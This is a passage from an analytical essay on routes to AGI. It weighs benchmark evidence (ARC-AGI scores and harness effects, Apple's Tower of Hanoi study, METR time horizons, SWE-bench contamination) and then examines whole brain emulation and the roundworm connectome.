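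The first big jump in scores came at the end of 2024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported that a preview of OpenAI's o3, which had been trained on the public practice tasks, scored 75.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computation. On ARC-AGI-2, however, the released o3 scored only 3.0 per cent in May 2025, and the best entry in ARC Prize's contest that year reached 24 per cent. Scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize's *Results*, a running list, shows 92.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and 95.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 in November.

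### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to try things, see what changes, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. The score depends on how many actions a system takes compared with people, so a model can finish a level and still score badly if it takes too many.

Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, reports that all the leading models scored below 1 per cent at the launch of ARC-AGI-3. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 0.50 per cent. The next models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, scored 0.43 and 0.18 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra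 on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard test conditions and 99.9 per cent in conditions that used OpenAI's own software features.

ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than machines, because even a model that solved a game might have to explore far more than a person would. It had tested about 500 members of the public, who were not chosen for skill at puzzles, and set its baseline at the median number of actions among those who finished each level. With OpenAI's features switched on, Astra beat that baseline on 96 per cent of levels and used 51.7 per cent fewer actions on average. The result is more impressive because the baseline leaves out people who got stuck.

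Astra kept notes as it played, recording the positions of objects, the rules it had found and its unfinished plans in a shorthand it made up for each game. One entry reads "P=(24,20), empty, facing west". In a separate experiment, Astra could also write and run programs. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it wrote a program to find routes, added others for combat and patrols, and compared their predictions with what happened on the screen. ARC Prize warns that this experiment shows what the model and its tools can do together, and that the human testers had no such tools.

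Astra built an explicit model of each game from its own observations, although its weights did not change while it played. This counts against the claim that LLMs lack world models. It also weakens the objection about continual learning, at least for things a system can learn in a single session. A game is much shorter than a job, so the results provide little evidence about whether notes can replace months of practice.

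### One model, two scores

The gap between 62.7 and 99.9 per cent comes from the harness, the software that supplies a model with its memory, tools and prompts during a test. An LLM with a reasoning mode writes out long private reasoning before each action. In the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it saved. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also preserved the private reasoning from one request to the next and condensed the record when it became too long.

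OpenAI had complained about the standard conditions in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. The model could see only its past moves and some brief notes, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

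In its reply, reported by The Decoder, ARC Prize defended a single standard without provider-specific settings as the fairest way to compare models. By September it was publishing both kinds of score. Astra's results depended on the harness far more than on how much reasoning it was told to do:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
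| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the adapter than with maximum effort in the standard harness. TNW also corrects its earlier coverage, which had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the two scores came from different harnesses. In the same harness, the score rose from Sol's 7.8 per cent to Astra's 62.7 per cent, still a very large rise for two months.

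The higher score is more relevant to premise (1), because the human testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, and a route to AGI may include whatever memory developers can build. The standard harness is better for comparing models, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in it.

OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games. People can solve every game, but most evidently don't play all of them efficiently.

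Astra's lead did not last long. By late November, ARC Prize listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 per cent, Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72 and GPT-6.2 at 100. ARC Prize does not specify which harness produced each score, but it lists GPT-6's adapter score, so the other three are probably not standard scores either. Some other systems were far behind. A version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash tested in October scored 78.1 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 but 5.81 per cent on ARC-AGI-3.

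### Apple's puzzles

The most influential evidence on the other side came from Apple. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle that could be made gradually harder. The reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones on easy puzzles. They did better on moderately hard puzzles, but beyond a certain difficulty both kinds of model failed almost completely. As the reasoning models approached that difficulty, they also wrote less, although they had room to write more. Landgrebe and Smith still cite the paper in support of their prediction about unfamiliar text.

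One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, the disks-and-pegs puzzle that Meyerson and colleagues used. To move n disks, you first move the top n − 1 out of the way, then move the largest, then move the n − 1 back on top of it. The shortest solution therefore has length

M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1, so M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1

"The Illusion of Thinking," a paper from Apple, asked models to list every move needed to solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The puzzle takes at least seven moves with three disks and 1,023 with ten. Suppose each move takes ten tokens to write and a model can write 64,000 tokens. It can then list 6,400 moves, which is enough for 12 disks (4,095 moves) but not for 13 (8,191). The model will therefore fail with 13 disks even if it understands the puzzle perfectly, and a marker who looks only at the answer will mistake the limit on length for a failure of reasoning.

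Alex Lawsen made this objection a few days later in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which originally named the AI model Claude Opus as co-author. Models did well with 15 disks when asked for a program that would print the moves rather than for the moves themselves. Lawsen also found a mistake in how the Apple team scored the river-crossing puzzle, in which pairs of people cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, but the team had counted these cases as failures. Lawsen later said he had written the reply partly as a joke, but he was right about the river-crossing puzzle.

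The output limit does not explain everything, though. As Gary Marcus noted at the time, Claude was already unreliable with seven disks and almost never succeeded with eight. Eight disks take only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens on the assumption above. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (July 2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for the moves a few at a time, and models still struggled at around eight disks. However, the models solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed.

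So some of the failures were real, but they look more like failures to carry out a long procedure than failures to find one. The Apple team found that giving models the procedure barely helped. LeCun's formula for accumulating errors could explain the sudden collapse, since a model that gets each move right 99 per cent of the time has only about an 8 per cent chance of getting 255 right in a row. The voting system that Meyerson and colleagues later built overcame this accumulation of errors even with 20 disks. *The Illusion of Thinking* was a fair warning about the unaided models of early 2025, but it did not show a limit on machine learning.

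### How long a task models can finish

METR measures something closer to ordinary work. Its researchers estimate how long skilled people take over a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and record which ones each model completes. They then fit a curve for the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

Here h is the time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. From 2024 on, the horizon doubled every 89 days, compared with every seven months over the longer run, although METR then corrected an error that had raised recent values by up to 20 per cent. In May the UK AI Security Institute estimated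 that the horizon for 80 per cent reliability was doubling every four months or slightly more.

A 50 per cent success rate would be far too low for most jobs. In METR's original study, the horizon at 80 per cent reliability was about a fifth as long as the horizon at 50 per cent. If that ratio holds, a model with a 12-hour horizon at 50 per cent is 80 per cent reliable on tasks of about two hours and 24 minutes. Extrapolating the same curve to 99 per cent gives about three and a half minutes, though this is hard to test because errors in a few badly designed tasks would dominate the result. But it shows how a system that sometimes completes a day and a half's work can still need constant checking.

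METR's longest measurements are unreliable for a different reason, a shortage of long tasks. To find a model's time horizon, the task length at which it fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. When it evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, it could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, and it warned that measurements above that length were unreliable with its existing tasks. Writing new long tasks is expensive because skilled people must be paid to spend days on each, and models improve in the meantime.

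### The case against benchmarks

Landgrebe and Smith devote much of their 2026 essay to showing that high scores prove little. Their main example is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real problems from public software projects. For each problem, a model has to change the program so that it passes the project's own tests. Leading models scored around 80 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people had checked, and developers regularly quoted the results when releasing a model.

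In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting these scores. Its staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed, and found material flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. They also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, which suggests that those solutions were in the models' training data.

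Memorised solutions raise a model's score, while tests that reject correct work lower it. About 82 of the 138 audited problems were flawed, which is 16 per cent of the full set of 500. If none of those could be passed honestly, a perfect programmer would score about 84 per cent. Scores near 80 per cent were therefore close to that limit, and any further gains might have come largely from memory.

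When SWE-bench Pro came out in 2025, the leading models scored about 23 per cent on it, while comparable models scored more than 70 per cent on the older test. Its designers built the new test to resist contamination. Landgrebe and Smith find the contrast striking, but they admit that the newer problems are also longer and harder. The two scores therefore don't show how much of the gap is due to contamination.

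Multiple-choice tests have similar problems. In a 2024 study that Landgrebe and Smith cite, researchers hid one of the wrong answers to each question and asked models to guess it. Some commercial models could, which is hard to explain unless they had been trained on the questions. A 2026 review of 55 studies concluded that no method of detecting such contamination works reliably in all settings. Scores given by LLMs are also unreliable. LLM judges tend to favour long answers, and citations or neat formatting can raise the scores they give even when the content is no better.

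Developers can also choose which results to publish. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking members of the public which of two anonymous answers they prefer, and some companies privately entered many versions of a model and published only the best score. If a company enters ten equally good versions, the highest score will on average be about one and a half standard deviations above their true level by luck alone. Landgrebe and Smith regard all this as an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

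They say the audits weaken the evidence that models have general intelligence but are not evidence that machines cannot have it. That is right, and it means the argument is of limited use to a defender of premise (1), because if the scores are worthless, they don't show that machine learning is failing either. The argument also works best against fixed, public tests. The essay does not discuss ARC-AGI-3, although ARC Prize had published Astra's scores a month earlier and the semi-private games come much closer to the kind of test that Landgrebe and Smith ask for.

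### Private tests and open problems

Keeping the questions secret stops a model from memorising the answers, but developers can still train it on similar questions because the format is public. OpenAI trained the o3 preview on the practice tasks for ARC-AGI-1, and anyone can play 25 of the ARC-AGI-3 games and write hundreds more in the same style. The semi-private games would be new to a model trained on those, but they would resemble games it had already seen. The scores alone do not show how much of the rise since March came from such training. Human testers had no such practice, though they had a lifetime's experience of other things.

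FrontierMath, assembled by the research group Epoch AI, is a similar private test made up of difficult mathematics problems with checkable answers. Its hardest problems, Tier 4, are meant to challenge professional mathematicians. When Epoch introduced them in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent. In June 2026 Epoch issued a corrected Tier 4 set of 43 problems, after finding errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. QbitAI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on the new set and had then solved the last problem still unsolved by any AI. This test is not fully private either, because OpenAI commissioned it and had access to most of the original problems, though Epoch kept some back.

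Unsolved problems are the strongest protection against leaked answers, because they have no known answer. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since the 1970s. According to the conjecture, if a network of points joined by lines has no line that is the only connection between two parts, you can choose closed loops that together use every line exactly twice. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. It warned that results without such proofs might contain errors.

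Lean removes most of the doubt about whether a proof is valid, but a person still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended claim. In November, the blogger thezvi mentioned in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* a claimed Lean proof, obtained with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. He had not yet written about it beyond that mention, and a claim this important needs independent confirmation before anyone bases an argument on it.

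If the results hold up, they are strong evidence against the idea that LLMs only rearrange answers they have seen. Human mathematicians often prove things by combining known techniques, and finding the right combination after others have failed for decades is a large part of what they mean by ability. This weakens the objection that the models' proofs combine known techniques. A better reason for caution is that companies announce their successes, and nobody can tell how reliably a model solves such problems without knowing how many it attempted. Mathematics also suits the models unusually well because answers are easy to check.

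### Progress and the route to AGI

ARC Prize had studied the models closely when it made a clear prediction about action efficiency, and the prediction failed within six months. Anyone who holds that learning systems cannot work out unfamiliar rules from a modest number of observations now has to explain Astra's performance in the games. But ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and it said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Landgrebe and Smith could fairly object that such games are nothing like the open, changing world their argument concerns.

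The ARC-AGI scores on a single harness and METR's measurements up to about 16 hours also support the claim of fast progress, but they do not show how far there is to go to reach general intelligence. If a 12-hour horizon doubled every four months, it would reach 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, in about two and a half years. It would still apply only to software tasks that METR can score, at 50 per cent reliability. Managing a hospital ward for a year is a different kind of task, and no length on METR's scale corresponds to it.

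Anyone who concludes that the route reaches AGI must assume that untested abilities will develop much like tested ones. One reason to doubt this is that researchers build tests from tasks they can write in large numbers and score easily, and reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. Researchers will therefore tend to overcome barriers sooner when they have a test for them. GPT-5.6's results are a reason for caution. In July 2026 it scored 92.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of adapting to new problems, but 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, which tests the same ability. The harness accounts for part of that gap but probably not all of it, since the model reached only 38.3 per cent on the public games even with OpenAI's own settings.

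The warning applies to sceptics as well, because the gap closed within months and without a change of paradigm. The 7.8 per cent would have been as poor a guide to September's results as the 92.5 per cent was to July's. These results don't refute the claim that scaling alone will not reach AGI, since the best of them came from models with further training in reasoning and, on ARC-AGI-3, better memory. The claim that machine learning contributes nothing to AGI is much harder to defend than it was in 2012, when Deutsch made it, unless its defenders decide in advance that no performance on any problem could count as evidence against it.

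## Brain emulation as a route that copies without explaining

Human brains already produce general intelligence, so an accurate enough working copy of one should produce it too. Whole brain emulation would make that copy in software. Similarly, a console emulator lets a modern computer run old games by reproducing what the console's chips did at each step, and its programmer need not know how the games work. *Feasibility of whole brain emulation* (Sandberg, 2013) describes the aim as copying biological intelligence "without necessarily understanding it".

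Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, turned the idea into a technical roadmap after a workshop in Oxford. They thought emulation had one advantage over artificial intelligence research in that its goal was well defined, whereas nobody could measure how far AI research was from success. Their central hypothesis is that building an emulator requires a database of the brain's parts and connections, and rules for how each part changes from moment to moment, but not an understanding of why a patch of cortex is organised as it is. If thought depends on some rhythm across thousands of neurons, a correct model of the neurons will produce the rhythm even if nobody knows it matters.

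As a route to AGI, the argument has five premises:

1. A computer can reproduce everything about the brain's activity that affects behaviour.
2. There is some level of detail at which a model can leave out everything smaller and still behave like a brain.
3. Technicians can scan a brain at that level.
4. Researchers can turn the scan into a working model, which means knowing how each kind of part behaves.
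5. A practical computer can run the model.

The copy would also need a body to control, but Sandberg and Bostrom think a fairly crude simulated body would do and would use a small fraction of the total computing power.

Emulating a brain to produce AGI requires less than the popular idea of "uploading" a person. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation with the full range of human behaviour and learning ability from one that also keeps a particular person's memories and skills. The first would be enough for AGI. A scan that garbled someone's memories would be useless to that person, but it might still produce a mind that could learn a job.

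### Matching outputs and copying causes

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "simulation" from "emulation", terms many people use interchangeably. A simulation matches a brain's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them because it has the same internal causes, at a chosen level of detail.

Their example of a simulation is an LLM trained on somebody's diary. It may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood event the diary never mentions, it will probably make something up, while an emulation of the writer's brain would either find the memory or report that it had none. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of its writer's brain.

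Sandberg and Bostrom give a stricter version of the distinction. Let x(t) be the state of a system at step t, I(t) its input and O(t) its output, where

x(t + 1) = f(I(t), x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t))

One system simulates another if the same inputs lead to the same outputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the other if both follow the same rule for getting from one state to the next, apart from a relabelling of the states. No copy of a brain could meet this standard for long, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny differences at the start soon become large. But real brains are also noisy, so Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer standard, in which the model's errors are smaller than the brain's own noise and the copy does something the original might have done.

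Zanichelli and colleagues also define a "minimal brain emulation", the least that they would call an emulation at all. They set its requirements on seven scales:

- the accuracy of the connections
- the share of the brain's neurons in the model
- the variety of cell types
- plasticity
- the detail inside each neuron
- neuromodulation, meaning chemical signals that change how whole groups of neurons respond
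- how finely the model divides time

The scale for connections, for example, runs from random wiring, through statistical rules, to a complete and verified connectome (a map of which neurons connect to which). The scale for plasticity runs from synapses that never change to connections that grow and disappear. A model counts as "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90 per cent of the neurons. An emulation that meets the minimum may still be inaccurate, because accuracy is measured separately.

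In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Maximilian Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 report, gives a shorter list of his own: a wiring diagram, some non-neuronal cells and signals such as hormones, accurate neural activity, and plasticity. He says there is no official list and that no existing model has all of these.

Under the definition, a model only has to copy the brain "at a chosen level of detail", so it can be an emulation even if its makers chose the wrong level. For example, a model could copy every spike of every neuron but fail to learn anything if learning depended on chemistry that the level leaves out.

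### Levels of detail and their cost

The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron is one of the simplest models that fires spikes. Suppose that every millisecond it loses a tenth of its charge, adds whatever arrives from other neurons, and fires if the total reaches 1. If 0.3 arrives each time, the charge goes from 0.3 to 0.57, 0.81 and 1.03, and the neuron fires on the fourth step. The model leaves out a real neuron's branching shape, its many kinds of ion channel (tiny gates that let charged particles through its membrane) and its internal chemistry, which changes with experience.

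An emulation can safely leave out the brain's finest details if the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, in which events on a large scale do not depend on the details of events on a much smaller one. Computers have it, since you can work out what a program will do from the ones and zeros without following the electric currents. A turbulent fluid lacks it because small eddies keep affecting large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain has a usable separation somewhere between single atoms and the whole organ, and they accept that emulation would be infeasible if it had none.

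They list eleven levels of detail at which a model might work. They don't estimate the processing power needed for the two coarsest, which treat the brain as functional modules or connected regions, or for the finest, which includes quantum interactions. Their estimates for running a human brain in real time at the other eight levels are below. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and each level down to the ninth adds detail to the one before.

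| Level | What the model keeps track of | Memory (terabytes) | Speed (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ |
| 4 | Spikes of single neurons, state of each synapse | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ |
| 5 | Voltages, currents and ion channels within each neuron | 10,000 | 10²² |
| 6 | Concentrations of transmitters and other small molecules | 10⁶ | 10²⁵ |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, activity of genes | 10⁷ | 10²⁶ |
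| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10⁸ | 10²⁷ |
| 9 | Where those complexes are in the cell | 10⁹ | 10³⁰ |
| 10 | Every single molecule | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ |

For level 5, Sandberg and Bostrom divide the neurons into about 10¹⁵ sections, each small enough to have a single voltage. Each section takes about 1,000 operations per step, at 10,000 steps per second, for a total of 10²² operations per second. The fastest supercomputers passed 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 2022, so level 5 would take about 10,000 machines of that speed. Sandberg and Bostrom call such estimates debatable, and their level 4 figure of 10¹⁸ seems to be a mistake, since its inputs multiply to 10¹⁹.

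In an informal poll at the workshop, the consensus was that emulation would need something between level 4 and level 6. The computing power required varies by a factor of ten million across that range. Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought that parts of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary, at least at first.

Better-designed neuron models can reduce the computation required. The classic Hodgkin–Huxley model of 1952, which represents the currents through a neuron's membrane, takes about 1,200 operations per simulated millisecond. Eugene Izhikevich designed a model that takes 13. By his count it can reproduce 21 features of real neurons' firing, compared with 19 for Hodgkin–Huxley. But its equations do not describe a real neuron's physical workings, so in the terms above it simulates a neuron rather than emulating one. A brain model built from such neurons could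 still be an emulation at the level of the network, because every emulation above the lowest level of physics has components that only have to give the right outputs. It is hard to know which of a component's outputs the rest of the brain responds to.

### The argument from physics

Defenders of Premise 1 usually appeal to a principle about computation. The original Church–Turing thesis, from the 1930s, is that a simple idealised computer can calculate anything a person could calculate by following a mechanical procedure. It does not mention brains. In 1985 Deutsch proposed a physical version, now called the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, according to which a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Ordinary computers cannot do this for quantum systems in the strict sense he meant, so he introduced the universal quantum computer as the machine that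 could.

If the principle is true, such a machine can simulate a brain. In quantum mechanics, the rule for an isolated system is

U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ)

Here H, the Hamiltonian, represents the energies and forces in the system, ħ is a constant of nature, and U(t) turns the present state into the state after time t.

Landgrebe and Smith accept that the brain is physical. They object that the principle is a conjecture and that, even if true, it is useful only to someone who already has H and the starting state. For a brain, these would have to describe about 10²⁶ interacting particles and the surroundings with which they exchange energy and information. They argue that nobody will ever obtain such a description.

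Landgrebe and Smith are surely right about the particles, and Sandberg and Bostrom agree that the physical version of the thesis does not make the computation feasible. The principle supports premise 1 but none of the other four. However, the roadmap never proposed to work from the quantum state. If level 5 is enough, an emulator needs equations for membranes and synapses and about 10¹⁶ numbers to describe the brain's state, one ten-billionth of the number of particles. Engineers can calculate how a bridge will bend without knowing where its atoms are. Landgrebe and Smith would answer that a brain is a complex system and a bridge is not. But then the disagreement is about premise 2, which the number of particles does not help to settle.

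The starting state may also be easier to obtain than they suggest. Sandberg and Bostrom mention people whose brain activity temporarily stopped when they nearly drowned in cold water. Some recovered and were still themselves. So a brain can apparently restart from its physical structure, and a scan of preserved tissue could capture the mind without recording the electrical activity of the moment. The emulation would probably have amnesia for the period just before the scan. The scan would still have to capture whatever sets the strength of each synapse, which is much harder to see than the wiring.

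Landgrebe and Smith add that even an exact simulation would reproduce only one history of a non-ergodic system and not predict an open environment. But a living brain cannot predict its environment either, and an emulation connected to a camera or a keyboard could, like a person, respond to events as they happen.

The fact that the brain is analogue while computers are digital is a weak reason to doubt premise 1, though some critics cite it. A neuron's voltage covers roughly 100 millivolts during a spike, and a 16-bit number can divide that range into steps of about 1.5 microvolts. The background noise in electrical recordings from the brain is tens of microvolts, so finer steps would mostly record noise. If thought depended on quantum computation, the problem would be more serious, because the scanning methods in the roadmap would not work. But the estimates that Sandberg and Bostrom cite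 suggest that delicate quantum states in neurons last at most about 10⁻¹³ seconds, some ten billion times too short to affect ordinary neural activity.

### What to include and what to leave out

The science writer John Horgan made the best-known version of the objection to premise 2 in Scientific American, where he criticized two projects. Dharmendra Modha of IBM had simulated about as many neurons as a cat's brain contains. Henry Markram of the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne, whose model neurons were far more detailed, said Modha's program was not even close to an ant's brain. Horgan thought the same criticism applied to Markram. Neither model had senses or could move anything, and their activity looked like that of a brain asleep or having a seizure. Horgan compared the models to the replica planes that Melanesian cargo cults built from palm fronds, which could not fly.

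He also criticized a popular estimate that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. The estimate assumes that only signals crossing synapses matter, but the brain may process information at levels above and below the neuron, in codes that scientists have not worked out and that may change with experience. The level of detail greatly affects the computing requirement, which ranges in the table from 10¹⁵ to 10⁴³ FLOP/s.

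Horgan's examples are old, and a model of the fruit fly's brain now predicts some of the fly's responses to sugar. Size is also no longer the main obstacle. In 2024, according to Asimov Press, researchers at Fudan University simulated as many neurons as a human brain has, but they had to guess the connections from an MRI scan much too coarse to show single cells. Zanichelli and colleagues, who would like emulation to succeed, agree with Horgan on the main point, calling it "a central, unresolved question" which biological details are necessary. Candidates include particular proteins, neuromodulators, gap junctions (direct electrical links between neurons) and glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom thought it very likely that an emulation would need undiscovered transmitters and ion channels, although they expected these to work much like the known ones.

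Horgan blames the uncertainty on ignorance of how brains work, but he doesn't distinguish between two kinds of ignorance. Nobody has a theory of the mind that explains why a certain pattern of activity amounts to remembering a face or solving an equation. There is also no theory of which details a model must contain to produce the right activity. Brain emulation would need the second theory but not the first. Similarly, someone copying a manuscript by hand in a script they can't read doesn't need to know what the text means, but does need to know whether the dots over some letters are accents or specks of dirt.

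Brain emulation lacks a theory of what to simulate, and critics are right to call this a real gap in the route. But it does not follow that emulation must fail because nobody can explain thought, since copying a brain does not require that explanation.

Emulators could include extra detail just in case it matters, as a cautious copyist would reproduce the dots, the stains and the colour of the ink. Sandberg and Bostrom expect early emulations to include more detail than later ones. But each extra level of detail requires more computing, and the scan has to capture it. Electron microscopes, which produced nearly all the existing maps of synapses, reveal very little about which molecules are present. A newer method swells the tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can see synapses. It can also label particular proteins, but researchers have to choose which ones.

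The two kinds of ignorance are not completely separate. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that emulation requires some understanding of function, because otherwise researchers could not recognise which data are relevant. Relevance also depends on what the copy has to do. New neurons take more than a week to develop, so an emulation that ran for a few days could probably leave them out. It would still need synaptic plasticity, because without it, Sandberg and Bostrom write, the result would be a badly confused mind, unable to form new long-term memories. An AGI would have to learn, so its synapses would have to change, a process in which about 200 kinds of molecule play some part. A handful of numbers per synapse may be enough to capture their effects, but in 2008 nobody could say so with confidence.

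The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum is more pessimistic. His *Everything and more* (2022) holds that emulation is at best no more compelling than other far-flung routes to superintelligence. *J. Phil. Critique of Ems*, a reply on the blog Overcoming Bias, objects that the paper never discusses those other routes. Machine learning may be one of them, and like emulation it comes with no explanation of why it should produce intelligence. But AI developers can more easily do without one, because they can try a new training method, see whether the model improves and try another. An emulation project that chose the wrong details might have to scan another brain.

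### Finding the right level in small animals

Zanichelli and colleagues reply that it is "a strictly empirical question" which details are essential. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional tests to guide complex “fidelity“ tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, likewise propose using functional tests to decide how much detail to keep. They see no fundamental reason why a simulation with enough biophysical detail could not behave indistinguishably from the original brain.

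The plan in the 2025 report starts with roundworms, larval zebrafish and fruit flies. Researchers would record the activity of an animal's neurons, map the wiring and molecules of the same individual, and build a very detailed model from these data. They could then simplify the model one feature at a time. If it behaves just as well without glia, for instance, later models of that animal can leave them out. Sandberg and Bostrom had suggested a similar approach, in which other models would be compared with a "gold standard" model at the highest possible resolution to see how far they could depart from it without a noticeable difference. If every simplification ruined the model, that would count against emulation, because the brain would seem to have no convenient level of detail at which to copy it.

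This is a good answer to Horgan because it describes how to find out what to include without first explaining the mind. But it is a plan for getting a theory that is still missing, and it may be harder to carry out than it sounds.

Recording an animal's neurons is often not enough to work out how they affect each other. Suppose neurons A and B always fire together, and between them they give neuron C a push of 6 units. Each might contribute 3, or A might contribute 5 and B only 1. A researcher can't distinguish these cases from recordings of normal activity, but can do so by silencing B, which leaves C with a push of 3 in the first case and 5 in the second. Zanichelli and colleagues want experiments that switch chosen neurons on and off, as well as recordings. A model that fits only the recordings could be right for the wrong reasons, like the LLM trained on a diary.

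A failed model is also hard to interpret, because it may lack an essential kind of detail or have the right kinds of detail but the wrong numbers. Researchers could respond to every failure by adding another layer of chemistry and never learn that one synapse measurement was off by half.

Evidence from small animals is better at showing which details a human emulation needs than which it can leave out, but the people building emulations most need to know what they can leave out. If flies cannot learn without some feature of their synapses, and humans have the same feature, a human emulation probably needs it too. The fact that a small animal can do without a feature is much weaker evidence that a human emulation can. A worm that lives for a few weeks might get by without a process that people need to keep a memory for fifty years.

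For this reason Sandberg and Bostrom planned a series of emulations, from invertebrates to mice and larger mammals, before humans. They also proposed a simple test that needs no theory of memory. Researchers would train an animal such as a snail or an insect, scan its brain, and see whether the emulation responded as the animal had learned to.

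## Whether a wiring diagram is enough: evidence from worms and flies

Critics say that nobody knows what a brain simulation must include. One possible answer is that it needs little more than the wiring, and researchers can test this in small animals whose connectomes are complete. If this is right, a model built from the wiring alone should respond to tastes, touches and sights much as the animal does.

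### Forty years with the worm's connectome

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is a millimetre long and transparent, and an adult hermaphrodite has 302 neurons. John White, Sydney Brenner and two colleagues published its wiring diagram in 1986, after tracing the neurons by hand through thousands of electron microscope images. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this work cost about $16,500 per neuron, compared with roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae.

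No one has yet produced a faithful emulation of the worm. Davy Deng, a doctoral student who works on digital brains at MIT, concludes from this in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that "a wiring diagram alone does not contain sufficient information to simulate a brain". Four decades of failure would be stronger evidence for this if more people had been trying. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, for any animal. Methods for recording most of a worm's neurons at once also date only from the 2010s.

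An experiment supports Deng's conclusion better than the failure does. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used worms whose neurons respond to light. They switched on one neuron at a time and watched the others through a fluorescent protein that brightens when a neuron is active. They measured how signals travel between 23,433 pairs of neurons in the worm's head, and the results differed from what models based on the anatomy predicted.

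Part of the reason was that neurons signal through neuropeptides as well as synapses. These small molecules drift through the tissue and affect any neuron with the right receptor. Randi and colleagues found many signals, some arriving in less than a second, between neurons with no direct connection. Many of these signals were missing in mutant worms with impaired neuropeptide release. The measured signals also predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the anatomy did.

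So the worm's connectome leaves out something important but fairly specific. Biologists can identify which neurons make a given neuropeptide and which have receptors for it. Deng wants to add two kinds of data to the wiring diagram: the chemical signature of each connection, and recordings of the whole nervous system while the worm behaves. Researchers can collect both without explaining how a worm decides where to crawl.

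The 1986 map shows where synapses are, but not how strong they are or, for the most part, whether they excite or inhibit the receiving cell. Most of the worm's neurons also do not fire spikes. Their voltage rises and falls smoothly, so a modeller cannot just use the simplest model of a spiking neuron.

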